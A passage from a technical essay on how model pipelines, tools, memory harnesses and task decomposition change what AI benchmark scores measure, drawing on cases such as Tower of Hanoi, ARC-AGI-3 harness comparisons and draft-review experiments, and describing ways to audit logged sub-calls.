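| Write down the new position | Model, if asked to | Model, with a check by software |
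| Recover from a slip | Model | Software, by voting |
| Stop at the right time | Model | Software |

The software checks more than the format of the new position. It rejects any position in which the disks from 1 to 20 don't each appear exactly once, so a reply that loses or duplicates a disk can't count as a vote. This is sensible engineering, but it means the software does part of the work of keeping track of the puzzle.

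The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about planning, because the pipeline chooses the strategy and divides up the work for the model. If a benchmark used the puzzle to measure planning, both of those tasks would belong to D_claimed. Meyerson and colleagues do not claim to measure planning. They distinguish insight (coming up with plans) from execution (following them), and say they supplied the strategy to study execution alone. They add that models given no strategy most often propose this same one, so supplying it probably saved the model little work on this famous puzzle. But finding a strategy could be most of the work in a puzzle that few people have written about.

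Even as a test of execution, the pipeline is narrower than a single long call. It shows that gpt-4.1-mini can very reliably apply two rules to a position it is given. It doesn't test whether the model can follow those rules for a thousand moves while keeping its own record of the position, which is where the models in *The Illusion of Thinking* failed.

Meyerson and colleagues anticipate two complaints about the puzzle. The first is that a short program solves it. They reply that the puzzle is a convenient way to study how a system of model calls scales to many steps, and that they don't use it for its solutions. The second is that real tasks tolerate a few errors. They reply that some safety-critical systems tolerate none, and that aiming for none exposes kinds of error that a researcher might otherwise overlook. Both replies are fair when the claim is about the system. A script that solves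 the task without a model is also less damaging here than on ComtradeBench, because the model does make each move. Voting only helps when the correct move gets more than half the votes, so a model that usually chose the wrong move would fail however many votes the software collected.

In a preliminary experiment in the same work, the model does some of the planning. For multiplication, some model calls propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and others vote on the proposals. The pipeline then solves the parts and combines the results, again with votes. With gpt-4.1-mini, enough voting brought the solve rate to 100% for two five-digit numbers and 95% for two six-digit numbers. The software still makes the model split the problem and sets how often, but the model has to find the split. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the million moves of whether the model can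 decompose a problem, though only for a task with a standard method of breaking it up.

### What a call loses in isolation

Pushkin and Abbé tested whether smaller steps are always easier, as the Hanoi result might suggest, on a second puzzle called Checkers Jumping. In this puzzle, n red and n blue pieces swap sides on a single row by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is only 168 for n = 12. As with Hanoi, each call received a strategy and the current position, and returned one move and the new position.

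With the model o4-mini, this method solved the puzzle in 14% of runs for n = 11 and in none for n = 12. Voting raised these rates to 76% and 16%. It helped less than expected from the Hanoi arithmetic because the errors were concentrated in a few hard moves, which the model got wrong more than half the time. When p is below 0.5 in the voting formula, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

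In most of these errors, the model chose the right move but then miscopied the board, leaving out one red piece from a long row of identical ones. The model has to copy the board partly because the pipeline requires each call to pass a complete position to the next. Llama's empty submissions on ComtradeBench had a similar cause. In both cases, a reader who saw only the score could mistake trouble with copying for trouble with the task.

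Pushkin and Abbé doubt that discarding suspicious replies, as in the Hanoi pipeline, would fix errors that the model makes so consistently. It might fix this one, because a parser that counted the pieces would reject a board with one missing. The higher score would then depend partly on the parser counting pieces instead of the model.

The paper's remedy, LEAD, gives the model back some of the context that isolation removes. The pipeline first prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts the move if all the replies agree. If they don't, it prompts the model to continue for eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before. It discards any continuation that contradicts the moves already made, then takes a vote among the rest. With this method, o4-mini solved 100% of runs for n = 11, 56% for n = 12 and 76% for n = 13. LEAD used about 5.6 million tokens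 per solution for n = 12, compared with 1.3 million for isolated calls with voting.

On its hardest move in the puzzle with n = 15, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when a call started at that position, but every time when the call started two moves earlier and worked its way there. The model could make the move, so a low score from isolated calls would have underestimated it. Changing where one call ends and the next begins can therefore change a score even when the prompts contain the same rules, the same strategy and a correct position.

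### Giving the model a tool

The same question arises with tools, which are a more familiar case. MatSciBench consists of 1,340 college-level problems in materials science, most of them with numerical answers. In one, the solver must find the minimum yield strength σ of a spring steel, given the energy it must absorb, U = 2.07 MPa, and its stiffness, E = 207,000 MPa. This requires knowing that U = σ²/2E, rearranging it to σ = √(2UE), and calculating 926 MPa. If the model writes a line of Python for an interpreter to run, the model still supplies the physics and the algebra, and the interpreter does only the arithmetic.

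*You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reports that o4-mini scored 74% on the benchmark with tools and 38% without them. This gap of 36 percentage points would mean that the interpreter accounts for about half of the correct answers. The paper also reports that changing the prompt moved scores by only 5 to 9 points across the benchmarks it examined.

The lower figure is hard to reconcile with the benchmark's own results. *MatSciBench* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 71.2% for o4-mini on the questions without images, and describes testing the Python tool only on models that don't reason at length before answering. The tool made little difference to the highest-scoring of these models. Llama 4 Maverick rose from 67.4% to 70.2% and Kimi K2 from 68.8% to 69.5%. The questions with images can't explain the discrepancy either. They make up 23.5% of the benchmark, so even if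 o4-mini had failed all of them, its overall score would have been about 54%.

Some other part of the setup, such as the prompt, the output limit or how the software read the answers, probably lowered the 38% score. The gap is good evidence that the pipeline matters, but it doesn't reliably measure how much calculation the tool did. An evaluator could settle this by rerunning both conditions with the same questions, prompt and scoring, and marking the choice of formula separately from the final number.

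A shared name can make such a difference between commercial models easy to miss. According to *Stop Reporting System-Level AI Reasoning as Individual Model Capability*, GPT-5.5 scores 41.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, while GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with tools and extra parallel computation, scores 57.2%. Because Pro adds both at once, the scores don't show how much each contributes to the 15.8-percentage-point difference.

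### Removing what a character cannot know

Sometimes the work stays with the model but moves from one call to another. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. In a typical test item, invented here, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and Ben moves them to a coat pocket. The question is where Anna will look for them. The correct answer is the drawer, because Anna didn't see Ben move them. A model that answers "the coat pocket" has used what the reader knows instead of what Anna knows.

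*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes a pipeline called SimToM that handles such questions in two steps: the model first reduces the story to what the character knows, then answers the question. The paper reports substantial improvements over existing methods. In the example, the first step should leave only the sentence about Anna putting her keys in the drawer, so the second step only requires finding the location in that sentence.

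Whether this defeats the purpose of the test depends on who or what does the filtering. If a person or a program had removed Ben's move beforehand, the model would only have to answer a simple reading question, and its score would not measure theory of mind. In SimToM a model does the filtering, and it can only do this correctly if it can infer that Anna missed the move. The final answer still depends on that ability, but only the first call uses it. An evaluator who inspected only the second call would correctly find almost no theory of mind there, but would be wrong to conclude the same about the whole pipeline.

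The pipeline does take over one part of the problem, noticing that Anna's point of view matters. Someone who hears the story and the question has to realise this unprompted, whereas in SimToM the developer has built it into the first prompt. A version of the method in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) even names the ability being tested, as the review instructions for TruthfulQA did, by describing the model as "performing perspective-taking for Theory of Mind". A model could therefore score higher because it can take another person's perspective when told to, even if it often fails to do so otherwise.

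That version also changes the second call's prompt, which now contains the first call's notes, the original story, and an instruction to use only the notes. A correct answer could come from the notes or from the model rereading the story. So could a wrong one, because the prompt still contains the sentence about the coat pocket that the first call was supposed to remove.

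## What is carried between calls and what the last call does with it

SimToM passes one set of notes from one call to another. A task that takes hundreds of calls needs a handover after each one, and whatever the software leaves out is lost unless a later call works it out again. The handover was easy in the Hanoi pipeline, where the software had to pass on only the disk positions and the previous move. It is much harder when the model has to discover the rules as it goes, because the board doesn't show what the model has learned.

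### What a call can remember

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of this kind. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to learn the controls and the goal by trial. A model receives each frame as text. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with that baseline, so wasted actions lower the score.

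Suppose that in one game, invented here, stepping on a blue tile opens a door, which shuts again after five moves. At move 40 the model works out the five-move limit. What the next call knows about the limit depends on what the software keeps:

- The full history contains every board and every move. The next call can infer the limit again, but it has to repeat the work, and a long history eventually exceeds what the model can read.
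- Notes contain only what the model chose to write down. If it wrote "blue tile opens door", the limit is gone.
- The hidden reasoning, which a model produces before its visible reply, contains the limit and also the explanations that the model has already ruled out.
- A compressed summary replaces a long conversation with a short account of it, which may or may not mention the limit.

In symbols, call t receives the current board oₜ and a memory mₜ, and produces some reasoning rₜ and an action aₜ. The software then builds the memory for the next call,

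mₜ₊₁ = U(mₜ, oₜ, rₜ, aₜ).

Two scaffolds can use the same model and game but a different U. If U drops rₜ, the model's reasoning reaches the next call only through the action and any notes the model wrote.

### Two settings on GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official scaffold of the time, which discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every action. The next call included past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so in long games the model lost the record of its early moves.

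OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's reasoning from call to call, and it used compaction, which summarizes the older part of the conversation instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The drop in tokens supports OpenAI's explanation. If the new settings had only made the model think longer, it would have used more tokens, but a model that no longer has to work out the game again before each move should use fewer. OpenAI has an interest in the result. It also reports one score for both changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Still, neither setting gives the model any information about the games.

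### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC Prize later ran OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model. It supplies all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features. For Astra, it preserves the reasoning state between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long conversations.

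The best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness, for $26,098, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, for $18,817. Both come from the Semi-Private set, whose games ARC Prize doesn't publish. The two scores used different reasoning-effort settings, so the full results give a fairer comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Adapter's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 pp |
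| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 pp |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 pp |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 pp |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 pp |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 pp |

The adapter costs less at every effort level, at $17,332 to $23,457 a run compared with $26,098 to $49,791 for the Standard harness. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. It also reduces the effect of reasoning effort on the score from 45.2 pp to 3.2 pp. Small differences among the adapter results mean little, because ARC Prize's policy is to report a single run.

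The bottom row is puzzling if retained reasoning is the main explanation. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter raised the score by 61.5 pp. Either the model still reasons at that setting, or much of the gain comes from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation. An evaluator could find out by testing retained reasoning and compaction separately as well as together.

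### Which score describes the model

ARC Prize says that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games through that interface. The adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it, when the scaffold doesn't cut off its reasoning after each move.

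TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* shows how easily readers can confuse a harness's contribution with the model's. News coverage, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness. With both models on the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. Astra's advantage over people in action efficiency also comes from the adapter runs, where, at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels.

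A shared interface can put some models at a disadvantage. OpenAI says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning kept in the conversation. Such a model may lose more when a scaffold discards that reasoning than a model that usually writes its plans in its visible replies. Adapters instead run each developer's model with different memory software, so a gap between two models could come from the software.

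The adapter score is the better evidence for the claim that Astra can learn unfamiliar games. The adapter keeps the model's reasoning and summarises its conversation, but it doesn't do part of the task for the model, as ComtradeBench's fixed code did, because it doesn't supply a game's rules or choose its moves. The Standard score shows that Astra does worse when it has to rebuild its understanding from its own notes. Those notes were unusually precise, but a plan such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", from a game with extending arms, records the moves without the reasons for them.

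Whether weak note-keeping should count against the model depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. ARC Prize lists exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution as the components of intelligence that ARC-AGI-3 tests, but not note-keeping. The human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier without one. In Messick's terms, having to write down every useful thought looks like an irrelevant difficulty, unless the evaluator wants to know how well a model can hand over its work to someone who has only its notes. Splitting a game into separate calls can therefore understate a capability, while splitting the Hanoi puzzle into single moves can overstate one.

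Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by the developers of a toolkit for building agents, reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 and compares it with the model's official 30.16%. The post mentions 25 games, the same number as in the public demonstration set, whereas ARC Prize tests leading models on the Semi-Private set. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, so easier games probably don't explain the score, but developers can study public games and tune for them. The scaffold also let Opus 5 search a log of the whole game and run its own code, and the model wrote 734 scripts. Even if the vendor's figure is accurate, it combines the effects of a complete memory and these tools.

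### What the reducer does with the workers' answers

The reducer also receives output from earlier calls. If it receives the item as well, it can combine the workers' answers, adopt one of them or solve the item afresh. The score depends on the workers in the first two cases, but if the reducer solves the item afresh, the score is close to what prompting its model directly would give and is little evidence of whether the decomposition was sound.

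A developer can try to restrict the reducer to combining what it receives. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) includes prompts for a merging call that receives a question and a set of facts or partial answers. The prompts tell the model to use only that input, to add no information or reasoning, and to output nothing if the set is empty. The last instruction is useful because a reducer that returns a good answer when the set is empty has clearly solved the question itself.

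A model call instructed to merge claims faithfully may still introduce errors. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a pipeline that breaks biographies into separate claims and merges claims back into prose. Its developers chose Llama-3-8B for the merging after noticing that two other models tended to leave claims out. With perfect splitting and merging, the text should have been 100% factual, but it was 94.4% factual for one source model and 92.7% for another. In five of 20 sampled outputs with errors, the merging call had introduced a false statement. The paper describes such errors as relatively rare, which is reasonable for this task, where the merging call has no conflicts to resolve.

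### When every worker sees the whole question

Gringras tested aggregation without decomposition in an experiment on answer formats. Three worker calls each received the full question, and a fourth call, which was also given the question, combined their answers. The experiment covered five models and 220 items, of which 160 tested bias, truthfulness or sycophancy and 60 were knowledge controls. Each item had a multiple-choice version and an open-ended version.

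| Format | Direct prompting, correct of 1,100 | Three workers and an aggregator, correct of 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 772 | 772 |
| Open-ended | 843 | 837 |

Aggregation left the multiple-choice total unchanged and lowered the open-ended total by about half a percentage point. These two results can't be compared across formats, because code scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open-ended ones. Totals can also hide gains and losses that offset each other. In open-ended form, aggregation gained two correct answers out of 50 on factual questions about AI and lost nine out of 350 on sycophancy.

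In the main study, by contrast, a map-reduce pipeline whose workers usually lacked the answer options scored 7.3 percentage points below direct prompting. The two experiments used different items and models, so subtracting one result from the other wouldn't show how much decomposition lowers scores. But the format experiment makes it unlikely that a final combining call is harmful in itself.

The aggregator may have had few disagreements to resolve. In the main study, Gringras set the temperature to 0 for every model that allowed it, which makes replies nearly repeatable. If the format experiment used the same setting, the three workers probably agreed on most items. The totals also don't show whether the aggregator adopted the workers' answers or reached the same ones independently.

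### Using a draft or solving the problem again

Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, designed an experiment to separate these possibilities. They studied the simplest pipeline with a last call that can see the item: one model, the generator, writes a draft, and a second model, the reviewer, corrects it. In the main setting the reviewer is the stronger model, so an improvement could mean that it fixed the draft or that it would have answered correctly anyway. They measured accuracy in four conditions:

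- x₁: the generator answers the question alone.
- x₂: the reviewer receives the question and the generator's draft.
- x₃: the reviewer receives only the question, with the same direct prompt as the generator.
- x₄: the reviewer receives the question and the same review prompt as in x₂, but with an empty draft in place of the real one.

For multiple-choice questions, the empty draft consisted of two sentences that said nothing about the question, followed by an arbitrary answer letter. For programming problems, it was a Python stub that did nothing. The total gain then splits into three parts:

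x₂ − x₁ = (x₃ − x₁) + (x₄ − x₃) + (x₂ − x₄).

The term x₃ − x₁ is the gain from having a stronger model solve the problem. The term x₄ − x₃ is the effect of the review prompt and an empty draft, and x₂ − x₄ is the effect of what the real draft contains. (Ning and colleagues call x₄ − x₃ the scaffold effect, a narrower sense of the word.)

They tested two pairs of models. In pair 1, GPT-5-mini reviewed Gemini Flash Lite, and in pair 2, Gemini Flash reviewed GPT-4o-mini. Each pair answered the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, 451 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and 1,054 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. These are all capability benchmarks, unlike most of Gringras's. The table gives percent accuracy.

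| Benchmark and pair | x₁: generator alone | x₂: reviewer with real draft | x₃: reviewer alone | x₄: reviewer with empty draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, pair 1 | 61.6 | 79.3 | 76.3 | 74.7 |
| GPQA, pair 2 | 33.3 | 87.4 | 89.9 | 90.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, pair 1 | 12.6 | 20.2 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, pair 2 | 11.3 | 37.5 | 41.7 | 39.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, pair 1 | 50.6 | 83.9 | 61.1 | 87.0 |
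| LiveCodeBench, pair 2 | 28.5 | 78.1 | 43.1 | 86.0 |

With pair 2 on GPQA, review raised accuracy from 33.3% to 87.4%, but the reviewer scored 89.9% without seeing any draft, so the gain is not evidence that it corrected the draft's errors. On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, the content of the draft changed accuracy by between −3.0 and +4.5 pp, and none of these effects was statistically significant. In the largest, the reviewer got 16 questions right only with the real draft and seven right only with the empty one. A benefit of that size may be real, but 198 questions are too few to tell. These drafts also contained only two short reasons and a letter, so a worker's full derivation might be more useful.

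On the programming tasks, replacing a direct prompt with a review prompt and an empty stub raised accuracy by 25.9 pp for pair 1 and 42.9 pp for pair 2. Ning and colleagues suggest that the stub turns the task into repairing a program, which leads the model to handle input and output properly and write a complete program. However, switching to a more generic stub, with no code for input or output, barely changed the results, so the review instructions are at least as plausible a cause of the gain as the stub's structure. A control with the review instructions and no draft would help separate the two.

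On LiveCodeBench, real drafts lowered accuracy by 3.1 pp and 7.9 pp compared with the empty stub. For pair 1, which the researchers broke down by difficulty, the loss was larger on harder problems. In one case, the reviewer kept the weak model's fragile method of reading the input when it could have written a sounder program from scratch. A reducer can thus keep poor work even when the prompt tells it to look for errors.

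The opposite problem occurs when the roles are swapped, because a weak reducer can make strong workers look much worse than they are. On GPQA, Gemini Flash's drafts were 89.9% accurate, but the final answers were only 57.6% accurate after GPT-4o-mini reviewed them. GPT-4o-mini scored 34.3% alone, so it clearly used the drafts, but it also overturned many correct ones. With the same arrangement in pair 1, GPT-5-mini's drafts were 77.3% accurate and the final answers from Flash Lite were 72.2% accurate, while Flash Lite scored 62.6% alone.

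A pipeline's final accuracy alone doesn't show which of these cases occurred. The 87.4% on GPQA mostly reflects what the last model knows, and the 57.6% reflects good answers that a weak last call partly spoiled. Neither figure measures how well a model revises a draft, although someone might describe either pipeline as a test of that.

### True parts that form a false whole

The result can be false even when the reducer uses every answer and every answer is true. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked models for short biographies of people who share their names with others on Wikipedia. Llama-2-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. A swimmer called Dick Hanley was born in 1936, and an American football figure of the same name died in 1970. Each date is correct for one of these men, but a reader would take the biography to describe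 a single person.

A single call wrote that biography from retrieved passages, but a map-reduce pipeline could easily make the same mistake. One worker would answer "When was Dick Hanley born?" and another "When did Dick Hanley die?" Each could find a correct page and return a correct date. Unless the workers' outputs identify which Dick Hanley each date belongs to, the reducer receives two dates with no indication that they belong to different men.

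FActScore, a widely used method of checking facts, also misses the mistake. It breaks a text into short statements and calculates the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports, and the Hanley paragraph scores 100%. Chiang and Lee's modified version, D-FActScore, first groups the statements that a reader would take to be about the same person, then checks each group against one person's page.

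Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models. Llama-2-13b-chat scored 94.8% on FActScore and 78.4% on D-FActScore, while Tulu, another open model, scored 91.9% and 83.2%. Their ranking reversed because Llama copied sentences accurately but was worse at distinguishing people who shared a name. ChatGPT's score fell least, from 98.3% to 92.1%, and it usually wrote a separate biography for each person it found. Chiang and Lee deliberately chose ambiguous names, so the gaps between the two measures would be smaller for ordinary names.

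Even without confusing identities, a text can combine true facts into a false claim by linking them wrongly. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the second doesn't explain the first. Their measure doesn't test such links, which the reducer in a pipeline would often add itself.

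The order of events can also mislead. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If a summary puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence. The paper's benchmark, MontageLie, was built from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A model split each summary into events, software shuffled them, and the model wrote a fluent story in the new order. People who checked 200 of these stories found that nearly all kept the events intact but changed the overall meaning.

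Zheng and colleagues then tested whether automatic checkers, given the source text, rated the faithful summaries above the misleading ones. They used AUC-ROC, the probability that a checker ranks a randomly chosen faithful summary above a randomly chosen misleading one, so 50% is no better than guessing. FActScore with GPT-4o mini reached 50.5%. The same model reached 64.2% when it compared the whole summary with the whole source, the best result of any existing checker they tested. Reading the whole text at once preserved information that separate checks had removed, but even with that information, this small and now dated model did not catch most of the deceptions.

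FActScore is a decomposed pipeline that grades answers instead of producing them. One step splits the text into statements, separate calls check them, and a simple average replaces the reducer. The benchmark is meant to measure whether the biography or summary is accurate, but the pipeline measures the share of its statements that are true on their own. Using such a grader can therefore change the task even when the model under test answered the whole item in one call.

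## Finding a changed task by reading the calls

Many of these failures leave traces in the text of the calls, so an evaluator can look for them without running the benchmark again. This requires a log of the full prompt and reply for every sub-call, including the system prompt, with identifiers that link each call to its item and score. Gringras, for example, had to exclude 66 sycophancy records because the stored prompt belonged to a different item. Comparing raw responses with their scores also exposed a faulty text pattern that had created a false gap of 48 percentage points on a knowledge benchmark. In a check of the scoring model, 905 of 3,975 saved results matched more than one request because the results had no call identifier.

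### A table of which calls receive what

The evaluator starts by listing the parts of the item that affect the answer. A part belongs on the list if changing it would change the correct answer. In the drug-trial item, deleting "NOT" makes three of the four options correct, and changing "over 65" to "under 65" leaves no correct option, so both belong. Relations between facts are easier to overlook. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives a useful rule, although it is for splitting claims, not benchmark items. A faithful split adds, removes and distorts nothing, and it keeps any causal, temporal, comparative or conditional relation, as well as who said what.

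The next step is to mark which calls receive each part. This table covers the version of the drug-trial pipeline in which the reducer gets the question and options but not the passage.

| Part of the item | Decomposer | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Reducer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial passage | Yes | No | No | No |
| Drug's name | Yes | Yes | No | Only if worker 1 repeats it |
| "Patients over 65" | Yes | No | Altered to "older people" | Yes |
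| "NOT" | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Four options | Yes | No | No | Yes |

A "No" isn't always a fault. For example, a worker that reports the trial's results for each age group doesn't need the "NOT", as long as the reducer applies it later. But when parts have to be combined, at least one call must receive all of them, either directly or through an earlier answer. Here only the decomposer receives both the trial's results and the limit "over 65", and it doesn't answer the question.

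The evaluator should also list anything in the calls that isn't in the item. For example, the second sub-question asks what is "common" in older people, but a side effect can be common in general without appearing in this trial.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) uses a similar list to check programs that a model writes for business planning problems. In its example, the correct program has an optimum of 590. Leaving out the fixed cost of opening a site changes the optimum to 315, and leaving out the sites' capacity limits changes it to 565. All three programs run, and the solver can report an optimal solution for each. A check for required terms catches both omissions and identifies the missing part, which comparing the final numbers would not do.

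The table takes a few minutes per item, so an evaluator would normally fill it in for a sample of items. It works only for text the evaluator can see. For hidden reasoning carried between calls, as in GPT-6 Astra's Provider Adapter, the right entry is "unknown", not "no".

### Searching for markers

Once the prompts are logged, software can fill in much of the table with very little effort by searching each prompt for text that marks a part of the item. Gringras did this for answer options, counting a match when a prompt contained a letter from A to G in parentheses or the string "Choices:". Across 723 logged map-reduce calls, 75 of 150 decomposer prompts contained a marker, but no more than five prompts did at any worker position.

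Some of the 150 items had no options, so the fair comparison for the workers' count is the decomposer's count, not 150. The counts can also include accidental matches. A second search, for words from the benchmarks' instructions, matched three decomposer prompts that didn't contain those instructions, because the users' questions happened to use the same words.

Paraphrases cause the opposite error. A sub-question such as "Was it headache, dizziness, nausea or dry mouth?" gives the worker all four options without any marker, so a search for markers misses it. Searching for the symptoms themselves would find it, but would also match any worker's answer that mentions them. Looser rewordings are even harder to find. *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (2022) includes a claim that a politician bought Tesla stock the day before a presidential order on electric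 vehicles. One sub-question for this claim is whether the purchases were insider trading, which is the point of the claim in mostly different words. Claims had one such implied question on average, and the implied questions shared fewer words with the claim than the literal ones did.

An older method compares whole vocabularies instead of chosen markers. *Text Modular Networks* (2020) measures the number of words in the original question that no sub-question covers, the share of new words that the sub-questions introduce, and the number of answers that no later step uses. In its example, the question "When was the 44th US President born?" might lead to the sub-question "Who was the 44th President from Hawaii?" A system can answer this sub-question correctly, but it isn't a valid step, as the new word "Hawaii" indicates.

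In the drug-trial item, the main words of the question are "side", "effects", "NOT", "seen", "patients", "over" and "65". The sub-questions use only "side" and "effects" from that list, and they add "drug", "common", "older" and "people". Comparing the two sets shows that "NOT" and "65" are missing, but it also flags the harmless change from "patients" to "people". Programs that compare vocabularies usually ignore very common words, and many ready-made lists of these words include "not", so an evaluator should remove "not" from the list before running the comparison.

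A marker shows only that the text reached the call. The drug-trial reducer, for example, receives "NOT" and all four options and still has to guess. In Gringras's search for users' political views, a match could come from a sub-question that supported the user's position or one that argued against it. Keyword methods can also badly misclassify replies. In the same study, a keyword classifier put the rate of information leakage in sub-calls at 39.3%, while a model judge put it at 4.4%. A search is therefore best for finding calls to read, and the evaluator should also read some calls without a match.

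### Checking coverage with a model

A model can recognise paraphrases that a word search misses. *If We May De-Presuppose* (2025), a study of automatic fact-checking, used Qwen3-32B to judge whether the generated questions, alone or together, addressed each part of a claim. By the model's judgments, the questions covered about 89% of the parts.

This figure probably overstates what workers in separate calls could have done. One example splits "San Jose is the biggest city in Texas" into "Is San Jose a city in Texas?" and "If yes, is it the biggest?" A worker that receives only the second question can't tell what "it" is. The model that judged coverage could tell, because the researchers gave it the evidence for the claim to help it interpret the questions. An evaluator who adapts this check should give the judge only what the worker received.

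*Guiding Through Complexity* (2024) uses a stricter test to filter simpler problems that a model has split off from a hard one. It prompts a model to check whether the solution to each new problem uses a condition that the problem doesn't state, such as "Jenny has 6 apples in total". If so, the problem is ill-defined. For a pipeline, the same test compares each worker's reply with its prompt. A figure in the reply that can't come from the prompt must come from the model's general knowledge, a tool or a guess. This test finds sub-questions that lack necessary information, but it misses the problem with the drug-trial workers, whose sub-questions are complete but are the wrong questions.

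### Reconstructing the question

Judging sub-questions by their results can miss a changed task. *Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA* (2023), which concerns questions about images, counts a decomposition as good if seeing it leads the model to the correct answer, because "simpler" and "logically related" are hard to define. This standard suits a developer who wants accuracy, but under it the drug-trial sub-questions would be good whenever the reducer happened to guess nausea.

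An alternative is to show the sub-questions to someone who has never seen the item and ask what question they are meant to answer. *RCoT* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest published method, in which a model reconstructs an arithmetic problem from its worked solution and the reconstruction is compared with the original. One problem asks how many 15-pound boxes a truck can carry over a bridge. ChatGPT's solution assumed each box weighed 16 pounds, so a faithful reconstruction would contain the wrong weight.

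A model asked to compare the two problems as whole texts usually did poorly because it missed details. Xue and colleagues therefore split both problems into lists of conditions and checked these one at a time. If an original condition doesn't follow from the reconstructed list, the solution left out or replaced that condition. If a reconstructed condition doesn't follow from the original list, the solution added it. They compared the questions separately.

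For a decomposed pipeline, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Collect the sub-questions and any other text the workers received. Leave out the reducer's prompt if it contains the item.
2. Ask a reader who hasn't seen the item to write the one question that these calls are meant to answer.
3. Split the item and the reconstruction into lists of conditions, and check each list against the other.
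4. Compare what the two questions ask for.
5. For each mismatch, quote the part of the log that caused it.

From the two drug-trial sub-questions, a reader might write "Which side effects of this drug are common in older people?" Comparing this with the original item would show that the trial, the "NOT" and the options are missing, that "older people" has replaced the more precise "over 65", and that "common" has been added. The same procedure would have caught the error in Khot and colleagues' letter example, because a task written from its sub-questions about third letters would differ from the item's task.

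The reader should also see the workers' replies in a second round, because a call can receive all the information it needs and still answer a different question. One of Xue and colleagues' problems involves a cave 1,218 feet deep. Explorers at 849 feet, travelling at a speed of 17, want to know how much farther they have to go. ChatGPT correctly found 369 feet, but then calculated a travel time and gave 22 as the answer. An information table would not reveal this error, but a reader who saw only the solution would probably reconstruct a question about time.

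No published study appears to have tested reconstruction on the logged sub-calls of a pipeline. The evidence from single-call arithmetic is encouraging but indirect. When ChatGPT revised its solutions using the mismatches it had found, its accuracy rose by 4.1 percentage points on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and by 5.0 points on a set of date problems. These gains depend on both detection and correction, so they don't show how many mismatches the method found. Feedback written by people helped more, which suggests that the automatic feedback missed some errors or described them badly.

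A model acting as the reader can miss a changed task or wrongly flag a sound decomposition. It may restore a missing condition because the question is odd without it, or recognise the item from a fragment if it was trained on the benchmark. It may also fail to reconstruct the item from a sound decomposition whose steps are very small. An evaluator can estimate both error rates by writing faithful sets of sub-questions by hand, deleting one condition from half of them, and counting the reader's errors on each half.

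Showing the reader both texts takes only one call. *CombiGraph-Vis* (2025), a benchmark of olympiad problems, includes a prompt for checking whether a solution addresses the stated problem or a different one, with quotations from both as evidence. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) includes a reviewer's form that lists what the question requires beside what the solution delivers. The form also works well for recording mismatches from the blind version. However, a reader who knows the item may assume that a vague sub-question has the same meaning.

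### Mapping who makes each decision

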